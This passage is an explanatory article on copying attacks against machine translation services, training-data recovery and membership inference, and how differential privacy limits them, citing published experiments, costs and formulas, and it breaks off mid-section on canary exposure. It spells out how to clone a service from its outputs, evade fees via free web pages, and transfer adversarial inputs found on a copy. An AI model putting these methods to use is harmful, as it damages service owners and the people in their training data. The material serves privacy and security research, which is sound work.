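# Copying and inversion attacks on machine translation services, and what differential privacy can do about them

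## What translation services sell, what attackers want, and what differential privacy promises

A machine translation service is a translation model that a company runs on its own computers and offers over the internet, either free or for a fee. Users send text and get a translation back, but never see the model. Each translation still carries some information about the model, and occasionally about the sentences in its training data. Researchers have used translations to train working copies of commercial services (a copying attack) and have recovered training data from the outputs of language models (inversion).

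Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what an algorithm outputs. Its inventors designed it for statistical databases, where the records describe people and the output is something like an average. Applying it to a translation service is more complicated because three parties have something to lose: the people whose text is in the training data, the users who submit text, and the company that owns the model. The point in the system where noise is added determines which of them differential privacy can protect and how much it lowers translation quality.

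### How a service produces a translation

Neural translation models handle text as tokens: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed list. One half of the usual design, the encoder, turns the source sentence into arrays of numbers. The other half, the decoder, builds the target sentence from left to right. At each step the decoder combines the encoded source with the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until the pick is a special end marker. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$ of $T$ tokens, the model's probability is therefore a product:

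$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search tracks several partial translations and returns the one with the highest total score. Neither involves chance, so the same sentence always gives the same translation.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, put the length of the token list at 5,000 to 50,000, and used 32,768 tokens for English to German. At that size, a translation of 25 tokens involves about 800,000 probabilities. Most services show the customer only the finished sentence, so someone studying the model from outside can't tell from the text whether the second most likely word was nearly as likely as the chosen one or far less likely.

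Providers now sell language models for translation as well. Google Cloud's product guide, *Google translation offerings*, lists both a standard neural translation model and a "Translation LLM". A language model usually has no separate encoder, so it takes the source text and any instructions as one sequence and continues that sequence token by token. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart from outside. Customers can also adapt either of Google's models with their own example translations, so the training data for a customised model may include a client's contracts or support conversations.

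### Distillation and BLEU

Copying grew out of distillation, a routine engineering method in which developers train one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. With full access to the teacher, they can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. They can also have the teacher translate a large number of sentences and train the student on the results, as though people had written them. This second method, sequence-level distillation, needs only text, and a copying attack is much the same thing without the owner's consent. Wallace and colleagues name two handicaps that copiers face. They don't have the teacher's probabilities, and they don't know what data it was trained on, so they may choose sentences of a kind the service translates badly.

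To judge a translation, researchers have long relied on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its word sequences match those of a reference translation, usually a human one. The calculation takes the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference (counting a repeated word no more often than the reference has it), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are those shares,

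$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty, never above 1, for translations shorter than the reference. Inter-system BLEU is the same score with another system's output in place of the reference. It measures how alike two systems are, whether or not either is any good.

A German example from Wallace and colleagues illustrates both scores. They print two translations of a sentence about the photon, one by Google and one by their copy of Google's system. Each has 38 words and punctuation marks, and they differ only in two articles. Google has "dem Photon oder dem" where the copy has "das Photon oder das". So 36 of 38 single words match, as do 33 of 37 pairs, 30 of 36 triples and 28 of 35 runs of four, which gives an inter-system BLEU of about 87. The two articles lower the score by about 13 points because every run that contains either of them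 fails to match.

Google's version scores about 38 against the human reference by the same count, and the copy's scores about 50. Yet Google's grammar is correct, because its sentence needs the dative "dem". The human translator built the sentence differently and happened to write "das". Researchers normally compute BLEU over a test set of thousands of sentences, where accidents like this largely cancel out. Even then, a gap of a point or so between two systems is weak evidence that a reader would notice a difference.

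Inter-system BLEU also needs a baseline, since even near-identical systems score well below 100 against each other. Wallace and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random seeds, and the two scored 62.1. In that setting, a copy that scores above 62.1 against its original is closer to it than a model retrained on the same data with a new seed would be.

### What an attacker may want

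*Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (Demelius, Kern and Trügler, 2023) divides privacy attacks on neural networks into those that target the model and those that target its training data. A public translation service adds another target, the text its users send.

An attacker who wants to copy the model's behaviour harms its owner. Companies spend up to millions of dollars on data and engineering for a commercial system, and a good copy lets a rival stop paying the fees or open a competing service. Copying need not harm any private individual, because it can succeed without revealing any training sentences. But the attacker can then run the copy on their own machine and see all its probabilities, and Demelius and colleagues point out that this can make later attacks on the training data easier.

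Attacks on the training data harm the people in it. The mildest is membership inference, which decides whether a particular sentence pair was in the training set. That can be damaging on its own: if a model's training data came from one clinic, the presence of a letter about a named patient gives away where the patient was treated. Inversion goes further and recovers content. A model may also show extractive memorisation, where it produces the full training translation after seeing only part of the source sentence. (Membership inference has a respectable use as well, since a client can run the test to find out whether a provider trained on the client's documents.)

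The third target is what other users type. Igamberdiev, Vu and colleagues (2024) note in *DP-NMT* that websites, e-mail clients and search engines all have translation built in, that people send personal data through it, and that providers may use the text to develop the system. If they do, the user's text becomes part of the training data. Until then, the risk is a leaked log or someone reading the traffic.

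Unlike most things a computer does with private text, translation reveals its source by design. Anyone who holds a good German version of an English letter can translate it back. Some of the wording will change, but the names, diagnoses and sums of money will remain, because a good translation preserves them. Noise therefore cannot hide the source from someone who holds a good translation. A defence for users has to keep the translation from that person or remove the sensitive parts before the text leaves the user's device.

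### The definition of differential privacy

Take a dataset $D$ and a neighbour $D'$, identical except that one record is missing. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, such as a training procedure whose output is a model, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

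The probability of any set of outputs with the record in the data is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability without it, plus $\delta$. This guarantee is meaningful only if the algorithm is random, which is why all the methods involve noise.

The idea behind differential privacy predates its definition. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, traces it to a 1965 technique for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. A person whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A "yes" doesn't prove that a respondent's true answer is yes, but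 the pollster can estimate the overall share because the proportion of yes answers is a quarter plus half the true share.

The term $\delta$ covers rare failures, and it has to be tiny. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record out of $n$ in full satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy software, therefore recommend a $\delta$ far below $1/n$.

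The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ grows exponentially with $\varepsilon$, from 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The slides also give an interpretation for membership inference, in which the attack's detection rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. Applying the definition to the attack's negative answers gives a second limit. The table shows the tighter limit for an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate and a negligible $\delta$.

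| ε | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% |

By this measure a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$ rules out almost nothing. Yet Ponomareva, Hazimeh, Kurakin and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, call $\varepsilon \le 1$ strong and $\varepsilon \le 10$ reasonable. They say the guarantee is not sufficient evidence of anonymity on its own only when $\varepsilon$ is above 10. They rely largely on experience, since real attacks on trained models fall well short of the table's bound, which assumes the worst possible record and an attacker who knows everything else about the dataset. Demelius and colleagues caution that the bound may be pessimistic or the attacks may just be weak so far. There is some reason to favour the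 first explanation for a translation service. *How to DP-fy ML* reports that measured leakage comes close to the bound when the attacker can watch training from inside, but stays far below it when the attacker sees only the finished model's predictions.

Cyffers defends large values of $\varepsilon$ with a different argument, which extends the coin survey from two answers to the 3,790 available emoji. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the reply is wrong 99.92% of the time. For the reply to be the true emoji three times in four, as in the yes-or-no survey, $\varepsilon$ must be about 9.3. A value that looks reckless can therefore correspond to a familiar level of doubt. The comparison is a little generous, though, because the emoji survey reveals much more about a person. Someone with no prior idea of the answer goes from 50% to 75% confidence in the yes-or-no survey, but from one in 3,790 to 75%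 in the emoji survey.

The arithmetic from the emoji example also shows how much accuracy a service loses by hiding a user's source text. If the user's sentence is the record, any two sentences must lead to nearly the same distribution of outputs. When there are $N$ possible sentences with $N$ different translations, and $\delta$ is zero, the service can return the right translation with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon} + N - 1)$. With a million possible sentences, 90% accuracy requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 16. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the user would get the right translation at most about three times in a million.

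No formula gives the right value. NIST, the US standards institute, finished its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in March 2025. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said that the balance between privacy and usefulness has no simple answer and has to be decided case by case.

### What counts as one record

An $\varepsilon$ means little without knowing what counts as a record, which is called the unit of privacy. For text, a record could be a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. The tiers in *How to DP-fy ML* assume that it is everything one person wrote, or at least that no person contributes more than one record.

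Training data for translation mostly comes as separate sentence pairs, so the sentence is a convenient unit to protect. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2024) shows the problem with this choice, using a corpus of customer support conversations in German and English. In one conversation, both the customer and the agent mention the same person's name. Protecting each line separately hides the effect of removing any one line, but the name still appears in the other.

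Under the general rule for converting a guarantee from one record to a group of $k$ records, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ grows much faster. In a worked example from *How to DP-fy ML*, each user contributes up to 20 examples and training has $\varepsilon = 2$ per example. The per-user guarantee then has $\varepsilon = 40$, a factor of more than $10^{17}$, and keeping the final $\delta$ near five in a million requires a starting $\delta$ of $10^{-24}$. The longest conversation in the support corpus has 99 lines. At that length, as Vu and colleagues warn, the converted $\delta$ can reach 1 or more, where the guarantee provides no protection.

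A carefully stated guarantee therefore specifies the unit it protects. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may hold several documents or part of one, and repeated sequences count as separate records. Some documents entered the training mixture as many as seven times. For text that appears in seven sequences, the conversion rule gives $\varepsilon = 14$, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

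Protecting whole documents instead of single sentences helps but does not fully solve the problem, because several documents can concern the same person. Igamberdiev and colleagues, who built software for training translation models with differential privacy, give this as the main reason services handling real sensitive data should not yet rely on such methods for text.

### Repeated releases and later processing

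When an organisation runs several differentially private algorithms on the same data, the privacy losses add up. The simplest composition rule sums their $\varepsilon$ values and their $\delta$ values. Suppose a service adds noise to its answers so that each one has $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with respect to the training data. Under this rule, a thousand answers bring the total to 100. A tighter standard rule lowers that to about 27 but adds one in a million to $\delta$, and a popular service gives a thousand answers quickly. This is why Demelius and colleagues say that a provider who adds noise to a model's predictions must limit how many it gives out.

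Training is easier to budget for because it uses the data for a fixed number of steps. DP-SGD, the standard method, clips each example's influence and adds random noise at every step, and an accounting program calculates the total privacy loss. The *VaultGemma* run took 100,000 steps within its $\varepsilon$ of 2.

No computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This is called the post-processing property. Cyffers thinks any serious alternative to differential privacy should have it too, because a defence tested only against known attacks may fail against a new one. If a translation model is trained with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers every translation it produces and any copy that an attacker trains on those translations, however many there are and whatever else the attacker knows.

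Differential privacy does not protect the service's owner against copying. Private training makes the model come out nearly the same with or without any one record, but the model still learns what the records have in common, such as vocabulary, grammar and the usual way to translate a phrase, and this is what an attacker wants to copy.

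## Copying a translation service through its own answers

An attacker can copy a translation service by having it translate a large amount of text in one language, then training a model on the translations. In 2020 Wallace and colleagues copied the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran this way. The copies translated almost as well as the originals, and the data for each could have cost as little as ten dollars. A year later, other researchers made copies that slightly outperformed the services on specialised text. By 2026, training one model on another's translations had become routine, including at companies that sell translation.

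### How the attack works

The attacker first collects sentences in the source language. These need no translations, so ordinary web text or Wikipedia will do. The attacker then sends each sentence $x$ to the service and stores the translation $\hat{y}$ that comes back. The stored pairs become training data for a new model. Training adjusts the new model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}, x)$$

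where $\hat{y}_t$ is token number $t$ in the service's translation. At each position the copy receives the source sentence and the service's earlier tokens, and training raises the probability it assigns to the service's next token. After enough sentences, it tends to choose the words the service would have chosen.

Copying a translation service through its own answers is called sequence-level distillation. De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *KD4MT*, a survey of 105 papers on distillation for translation, that it is the only standard form of distillation that works on a closed commercial service. The copier can also choose any design, size and token list for the new model, because only text passes from one model to the other.

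Wallace and colleagues first tried the attack on models they had trained themselves, so that they could vary one condition at a time. The original model, a Transformer, which is the standard design for neural translation, scored 34.6 BLEU translating German TED talks into English. A copy with the same design, trained on the same German sentences paired with the original's translations, scored 34.4.

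Real attackers know neither the design nor the training sentences. A copy trained instead on European Parliament proceedings, with about three times as many sentences, scored 33.9. A copy with a convolutional design, which processes words in fixed windows, scored 34.2. A copy with both the different data and the different design scored 33.8, only 0.8 points below the original. The copies also scored about the same as the original on news, which none of the systems had trained on. The original scored 19.8 and the copies between 18.9 and 19.9.

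Inter-system BLEU fell further, from 69.7 for the copy with the same design and data to 63.2 for the one that differed in both, just above the 62.1 baseline for a retrained model. A copy can therefore have most of the original's translation quality without matching its exact wording.

### The copies of Google, Bing and Systran

To copy the commercial services, Wallace and colleagues had each one translate the English half of WMT14, a public research collection of about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. They then trained a large Transformer on the results. Each service scored about as well on WMT14's training portion as on its test portion, which suggests that the services had never trained on these sentences.

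The table gives their BLEU scores on news, which resembles the sentences they had sent, and on TED talks, which do not. The inter-system scores are for news.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | TED: service | TED: copy | Inter-system BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

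According to the paper's summary, the copies scored within 0.6 points of the services on news and within 0.9 on TED talks. The inter-system scores are harder to interpret because the 62.1 baseline comes from German-to-English TED talks, and there is no matching figure for English-to-German news.

WMT14 already includes human translations, so a copier could train on those without querying a service. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) reports that a Transformer of the same large design, trained on the human translations, scored 28.2 on the same news test. The copies of Google and Bing scored more than three points higher. The results come from different laboratories, and differences in training and scoring may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The copy of Systran, at 27.6, did no better than the model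 trained on human translations. How much a copier gains therefore depends on how far the service is ahead of what anyone can build from public data.

Google's lead over the best public system was much larger in Nepali to English, where Google scored 22.1 on a standard test and the public system scored 15.1. Wallace and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and about two million from web pages, had Google translate them, and trained a copy that scored 22.0. They used no human translations and never saw Google's training data. Differential privacy would not have stopped them, because they copied Google's general ability to translate Nepali.

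### Why machine translations are easier to learn from

In the simulations, one copy was trained on the same source sentences as the original, but with the original's output in place of the human translations. This copy learned faster than the original had. Because the source sentences were the same, the difference came from the translations.

Human translators have many acceptable ways to render a sentence, and a training set mixes the habits of many translators. A model trained on it has to spread its probability over all of them. A translation model that returns its most probable answer picks the same wording far more consistently. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of word choices, averaged over the source vocabulary $V$:

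$$C = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} H(y \mid x), \qquad H(y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the share of cases in which the source word $x$ corresponds to the target word $y$. If translators split evenly between two words, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If a machine uses one of the two 95% of the time, the entropy is 0.20, and a student model has much less to learn.

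To show this effect, Zhou and colleagues built a training set in which every English sentence had a German, a Spanish and a French translation, with nothing to indicate which language to produce. Its complexity $C$ was 3.67. Keeping one randomly chosen translation per sentence lowered it to 3.30. They then trained an ordinary translation model on the full set and used it to translate the English sentences. Its output had a complexity of 2.64, lower than the 2.81 of the human Spanish translations alone. The model translated each sentence into one language, and which language it used depended on patterns in the English that a student model could learn.

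Word order also becomes simpler. In one of their examples, an English sentence begins "For more than 30 years, Josef Winkler has been writing from the heart". The human translator used a German idiom for writing something off one's soul and moved "more than 30 years" to the middle. The model began with "Seit mehr als 30 Jahren" and followed the English almost phrase by phrase. Its German is less idiomatic, but the link between source and translation is easier to learn.

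How the teacher picks its words greatly affects how well the student translates. Zhou and colleagues had one teacher translate the same data in several ways and trained a student on each version. The student scored 6.6 BLEU when the teacher drew its words at random according to their probabilities, 18.9 when it used greedy decoding, and 19.5 when it used beam search. These students produced all the words of a translation at once, which makes their output unusually poor when several answers are possible, so an ordinary copy would show a smaller difference. Even so, a service that always returns its best translation gives a copier convenient training data.

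Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, explain in general terms why training on a teacher's output works and what the student loses by it. They generated data in eight clusters and fitted a model that could represent only one. Fitted directly to the data, the model was centred on the empty space between the clusters, so it covered them all badly and most of its output resembled none of the data. They then had a somewhat larger teacher generate points mainly from its most probable region and trained the small model on those. The average log-probability of the small model's output under the true distribution rose from −20.26 to −0.70. The average log-probability it gave to the real data fell from −2.64 to −42.45, because it no longer covered most of the clusters. They found the same trade-off between quality and coverage in small language models.

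A translation copy is probably missing rare words and less common phrasing. De Gibert and colleagues collect evidence that distilled translation models do worse on infrequent words, vary their wording less, rely more on gender stereotypes when translating occupations, invent content more often, and memorise more of their training text. A test set contains few rare words, so a copy can get many of them wrong and still score within half a BLEU point of the service.

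### What the translations cost

Wallace and colleagues estimated the price of their English–German data, leaving out the cost of training. The English side of WMT14 has 640,654,771 characters. Google charged $20 per million characters after the first 500,000, for a total of about $12,803. Bing sold a $6,000 monthly subscription for up to a billion characters, so one month's subscription would have covered the whole set, with 359 million characters left over.

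They also estimated the cost of avoiding payment by sending the sentences through a service's free web page. At five seconds per sentence, 4,468,840 sentences take 6,207 machine-hours. The cheapest rented cloud machine cost $0.0016 an hour, for a total of about $10. One machine would need more than eight months, but a hundred would finish in under three days for the same money. The estimate holds only if the provider does nothing to stop them, which was realistic in 2020 because many free translation pages set no limit on the number of requests.

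As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* still lists 20 dollars per million characters for the standard translation model. Google now also sells translation by a language model, charging for both input and output characters. In Google's price example, 3,100 characters of source text produce 3,300 characters of translation. At that ratio, translating the English side of WMT14 would produce about 682 million characters.

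| Source of the translations | List price | Cost for WMT14 |
|---|---|---|
| Google standard model, 2020 and 2026 | $20 per million characters in | $12,803 |
| Bing subscription, 2020 | $6,000 a month for up to a billion characters | $6,000 |
| Free web page, 2020 | $0.0016 per machine-hour | about $10 |
| Google language model, 2026 | $10 per million in, $10 per million out | about $13,200 |
| Google adaptive translation, 2026 | $25 per million in, $25 per million out | about $33,100 |

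Adaptive translation, a language-model product, is more expensive. Even at that price, the data needed to copy a service costs very little compared with the millions of dollars a company may spend building a commercial system. A provider could charge heavy users more, but this would also affect the many legitimate customers who translate hundreds of millions of characters.

### Errors found on a copy also affect the service

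A copy can also help its owner find inputs that cause mistakes. The owner can see the copy's internal values, which makes the search much easier, and can then try those inputs on the real service. Wallace and colleagues did this in April 2020 with 200 news sentences. For each, they looked for a small change to the English that would turn a chosen word in the German translation into its opposite. They succeeded on the copies for 77% to 87.5% of the sentences, changing roughly a tenth of the input.

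Of the changes that worked on a copy, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. That is about 10% to 19% of all 200 sentences. In one case, Google turned a temperature above 100°F into 22°C. Researchers also made garbled inputs that a copy translated into offensive or threatening sentences, and 11% to 17.5% of those had the same effect on the real services.

Some of this carry-over would happen without copying, because translation models with similar designs tend to share weaknesses. To measure this, Wallace and colleagues ran the search on a model trained on WMT14's human translations, and 8.8% of the errors carried over to Google. They estimated that searching on the copy instead about doubled the rate.

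Mistranslations can do harm. A few years earlier, Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and the person who posted it was arrested. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies, along with a proposed defence that returns misleading translations, and deleted their copies. Those errors may well be gone, but any service that someone can copy closely is still at risk.

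### Copies that beat the service in a new domain

Wallace and colleagues tried to match the services, while Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, asked whether a copier could outperform them by specialising in one subject. A company that wants to translate legal documents, for example, has plenty of untranslated legal text and does not need its copy to translate text about sport well. It can also query several services and combine their answers.

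They tested German-to-English translation in two domains, using about two million sentences of European law and 579,000 from the Koran. They had Google and Bing translate the German, then trained copies on the results, starting from mBART, a model already trained on text in many languages. For a combined copy, they trained on both services' translations of every sentence. They scored the services and the copies against human translations of 1,000 further sentences per domain.

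| Domain | Service | Service's BLEU | Copy's BLEU | Cost of translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Google | 30.43 | 31.99 | $6,822 |
| Law | Bing | 34.22 | 35.45 | $3,396 |
| Law | Both | – | 34.94 | $10,218 |
| Koran | Google | 14.31 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Koran | Bing | 13.24 | 13.71 | $590 |
| Koran | Both | – | 15.25 | $1,801 |

Every copy scored higher than the service or services it learned from. The copy trained on both services was the best for the Koran, but the copy of Bing alone did better on law. Bing itself scored almost four points higher than Google on law, and adding Google's weaker translations seems to have made the combined copy worse.

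The gains over a single service range from 0.3 to 1.6 points. They are larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which was about a tenth of a point or less, but a reader might not notice most of them. The copies also scored well below a standard Transformer trained on human translations, which reached 38.52 on law and 19.49 on the Koran. Human translation is impractical for most buyers, however. Xu and colleagues estimate that it would cost $1.6 million for the two million legal sentences, over 150 times the bill for both services.

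mBART's earlier training may have contributed to the gains, so the tests on their own models are cleaner evidence. Those models had learned from general text, and the copies started from scratch. On law, a copy with the same design as its original scored 23.82 against 23.33. A copy of a larger model scored 25.48 against 24.33, and a copy of both reached 25.74. The results for the Koran were much closer, and there the copy of the larger model fell just short of it, with 10.30 against 10.33.

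In another test, the general training data was split into four parts and a separate model was trained on each. These weaker models scored between 20.68 and 21.01 on law. Copies of single models scored between 21.67 and 22.60, and a copy trained on the answers of all four reached 22.97, close to the 23.33 of a model trained on all the data. A copier can thus gain some of the benefit of pooling competing companies' private data without seeing any of it.

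The reason for the improvement is less clear. Xu and colleagues give a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$\epsilon_{\text{copy}} \le \epsilon_{\text{service}} + 2d + \Delta$$

The copy's error in the new domain is at most the service's error in its home domain, plus twice the distance $d$ between the domains, plus a term $\Delta$ for how much the copy and the service disagree. This bound limits the copy's error, but it cannot explain why a copy would make fewer mistakes than the service, because a perfect copy, with $\Delta = 0$, would satisfy it while making all the same mistakes. A more likely explanation is that the copy uses its whole capacity for one kind of text, and that the service's occasional mistakes are too irregular for the copy to learn.

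### What had changed by 2026

These experiments tested the services as they were in 2020 and 2021 and scored translations only with BLEU. De Gibert and colleagues recommend newer scores such as COMET, which usually agree better with human judgement. Newer scores would not change the basic finding that translations are enough to train a competitive model, because developers now routinely rely on that finding. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) calls it common practice to train a weaker model on data written by a more capable one.

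Companies do this with their own models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google trained its TranslateGemma translation models partly on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its general language models. It aimed for up to 10,000 examples per language pair, far fewer than the 4.5 million of 2020. To choose them, Google sampled a million source passages per language pair and had Gemini translate each one twice to find the passages most likely to help. It then generated 128 translations of each selected passage and used an automatic quality score to pick the best. For 10,000 examples, this takes about 3.3 million translations, so an outsider who followed the same procedure would need much less training but not many fewer queries.

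Developers outside the large companies also use closed services as teachers. De Gibert and colleagues cite several projects that trained translation models on the output of OpenAI's GPT models, often for languages with little data. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) lists as advantages that its method needs text in only one language and works through a paid interface when the teacher model itself is inaccessible. The technique is the same as in the 2020 attack, but whether its use counts as an attack depends on the owner's consent and the terms of use.

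Copiers also need commercial services less than they used to. The *Dynamic Lagging* project produced 20 million sentence translations for each of three language pairs with Qwen3-8B, a model that anyone can download. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a European collection of training data, includes machine translations of web text into 36 languages, with 2.3 trillion tokens from one source alone. For widely used languages, a developer can get a large set of machine translations without querying Google or Bing. Developers have more reason to copy a commercial service where public models are weak, as they once were in Nepali, where Google led. De Gibert and colleagues, whose survey runs to October 2025, found that the strongest language-model translators were still proprietary and that most open language models trailed dedicated translation systems, especially in languages with little data.

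General language models, for which translation is one task among many, are now more valuable targets than translation services. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD."*, copied selected abilities of a commercial language model with 175 billion parameters into a model with 8 billion. On tasks that need extra knowledge, including translation, the copy scored within about three percentage points of the original. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites the 2020 translation attack as one of the technical foundations of today's campaigns, in which copiers spread their queries to language models across many accounts.

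The simple attack remains competitive with more elaborate training methods. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six copying methods, using 1,000 queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for each and training 8-billion-parameter copies. Plain training on the answers, as in 2020, averaged 61.1% accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The best of the newer methods scored almost the same, and the method proposed by Liang and colleagues scored 57.4%.

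Liu and colleagues also found that a copy can solve the same problems as its source without writing like it. One method kept only the answers extracted from the source's text. The resulting copy reached 61.05% accuracy, but its writing scored 0.07 for similarity to the source's, compared with 0.34 for plain training. Accuracy and style are harder to separate in translation, because the answer is the text itself.

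Their tests did not include translation, and their copies began as capable chat models. Plain training gave about the same accuracy with 100 queries as with 10,000, so the copies probably had much of their ability before the copying started. Wallace and colleagues' copies had to learn German from the services' answers. A copier today can start with a model that already translates and use the answers only to close the remaining gap with the service, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how much someone has copied.

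## Recovering training data from a translation service or from a copy of it

Attackers have had far more success copying translation services than recovering their training data. Someone who sees only the translations can hardly tell whether a particular sentence was in the training data. Recovering text requires extra information, such as most of a training sentence or access to the model's probabilities. So far, these attacks have recovered mainly stock phrases, web boilerplate and secrets that researchers planted in the data. A copy of a service can also leak the original's training data, although experiments have produced conflicting results about how much passes to the copy.

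### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Hisamoto, Post and Duh, 2019) sets up the problem for translation with three characters. Alice runs the service, Bob tries to tell which sentence pairs she trained it on, and Carol referees. Carol gave Alice about ten million German–English sentence pairs, which she used to train a strong translation model. Bob received about 5.5 million of the same pairs, which is more help than a real attacker could count on. Carol then gave him 50,000 test pairs in random order, half of which were in Alice's training data.

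Bob could have Alice translate each German sentence once and compare the result with the English in the pair. A close match might mean that her model had memorised the pair, or only that it translates well. To distinguish the two, Bob trained shadow models, translation models meant to behave like Alice's, on different portions of his own data. He knew which pairs each shadow model had trained on, so he could use their translations to train a classifier. The classifier's inputs were the number of runs of one to four words that matched the human translation and the sentence's BLEU score.

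The attack failed. Bob tried five types of classifier, and their accuracy on Alice's pairs was between 49.9% and 50.4%, no better than guessing. The classifiers did hardly any better on a shadow model they had not trained on, so the differences between Alice's model and Bob's were not the main problem. Hisamoto and colleagues also tried adding the model's score for its own translation, adding a separate estimate of translation quality, and using a pre-trained language model as the classifier, but none of these helped.

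Earlier membership attacks worked well on models that sort images into categories, because those models often return a probability for every category. A translation service returns only one sentence out of a vast number of possible ones. The size of the training set probably matters too. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. They attributed this to the models training only a few times on large datasets, and to the similarity between text inside and outside the training set.

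Some of Bob's other results look much better than they are. In a test on sentences from the Koran, a kind of text that Alice had not trained on, the correct answer was always "not in the training data". One classifier was right about 94.1% of the sentences, but another of the five scored 100% by giving that answer every time.

Bob did better when he judged 500 sentences at a time, all from inside the training data or all from outside. On his own held-out shadow models, accuracy rose to between 62.5% and 70%. On Alice's model it stayed at 50% to 52%, because her translations had higher BLEU scores than his shadow models' and the classifiers treated higher BLEU as a sign of membership. After Bob corrected for the difference, two of the five classifiers reached 59% and 61%. This is fairly weak evidence, because the 50,000 test pairs make only 100 groups and the standard error is about five points.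 Hisamoto and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a translation contest might want more than 60% accuracy before manually checking an entry for cheating, and that a provider giving clients a strong privacy guarantee might need more than 90%.

The risk is probably higher for a model that a client has fine-tuned on a small set of documents. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned language models. The attack focuses on positions where the model's top prediction is wrong, because training on a text raises the probability of its actual next token even when another token remains more likely. The attack needs the probability of every token, which translation services usually withhold.

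*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes another attack, which needs only the text a model produces. The attacker has a language model continue the opening of a document many times and measures how closely the continuations match the real text. A translation service normally returns the same output for the same input, so Bob would have to vary his input instead.

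### A secret number in an English–Vietnamese model

Model owners can measure memorisation more precisely, because they can plant a secret in the training data and then check the probability the model assigns to it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) with an English–Vietnamese model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. They added a canary, the sentence "My social security number is" followed by random digits, together with its Vietnamese translation. After training, they compared the canary's probability with those of the same sentence containing other digits.

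If $R$ is the set of possible numbers, and the canary's rank is its place in the list of all of them from most to least probable, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

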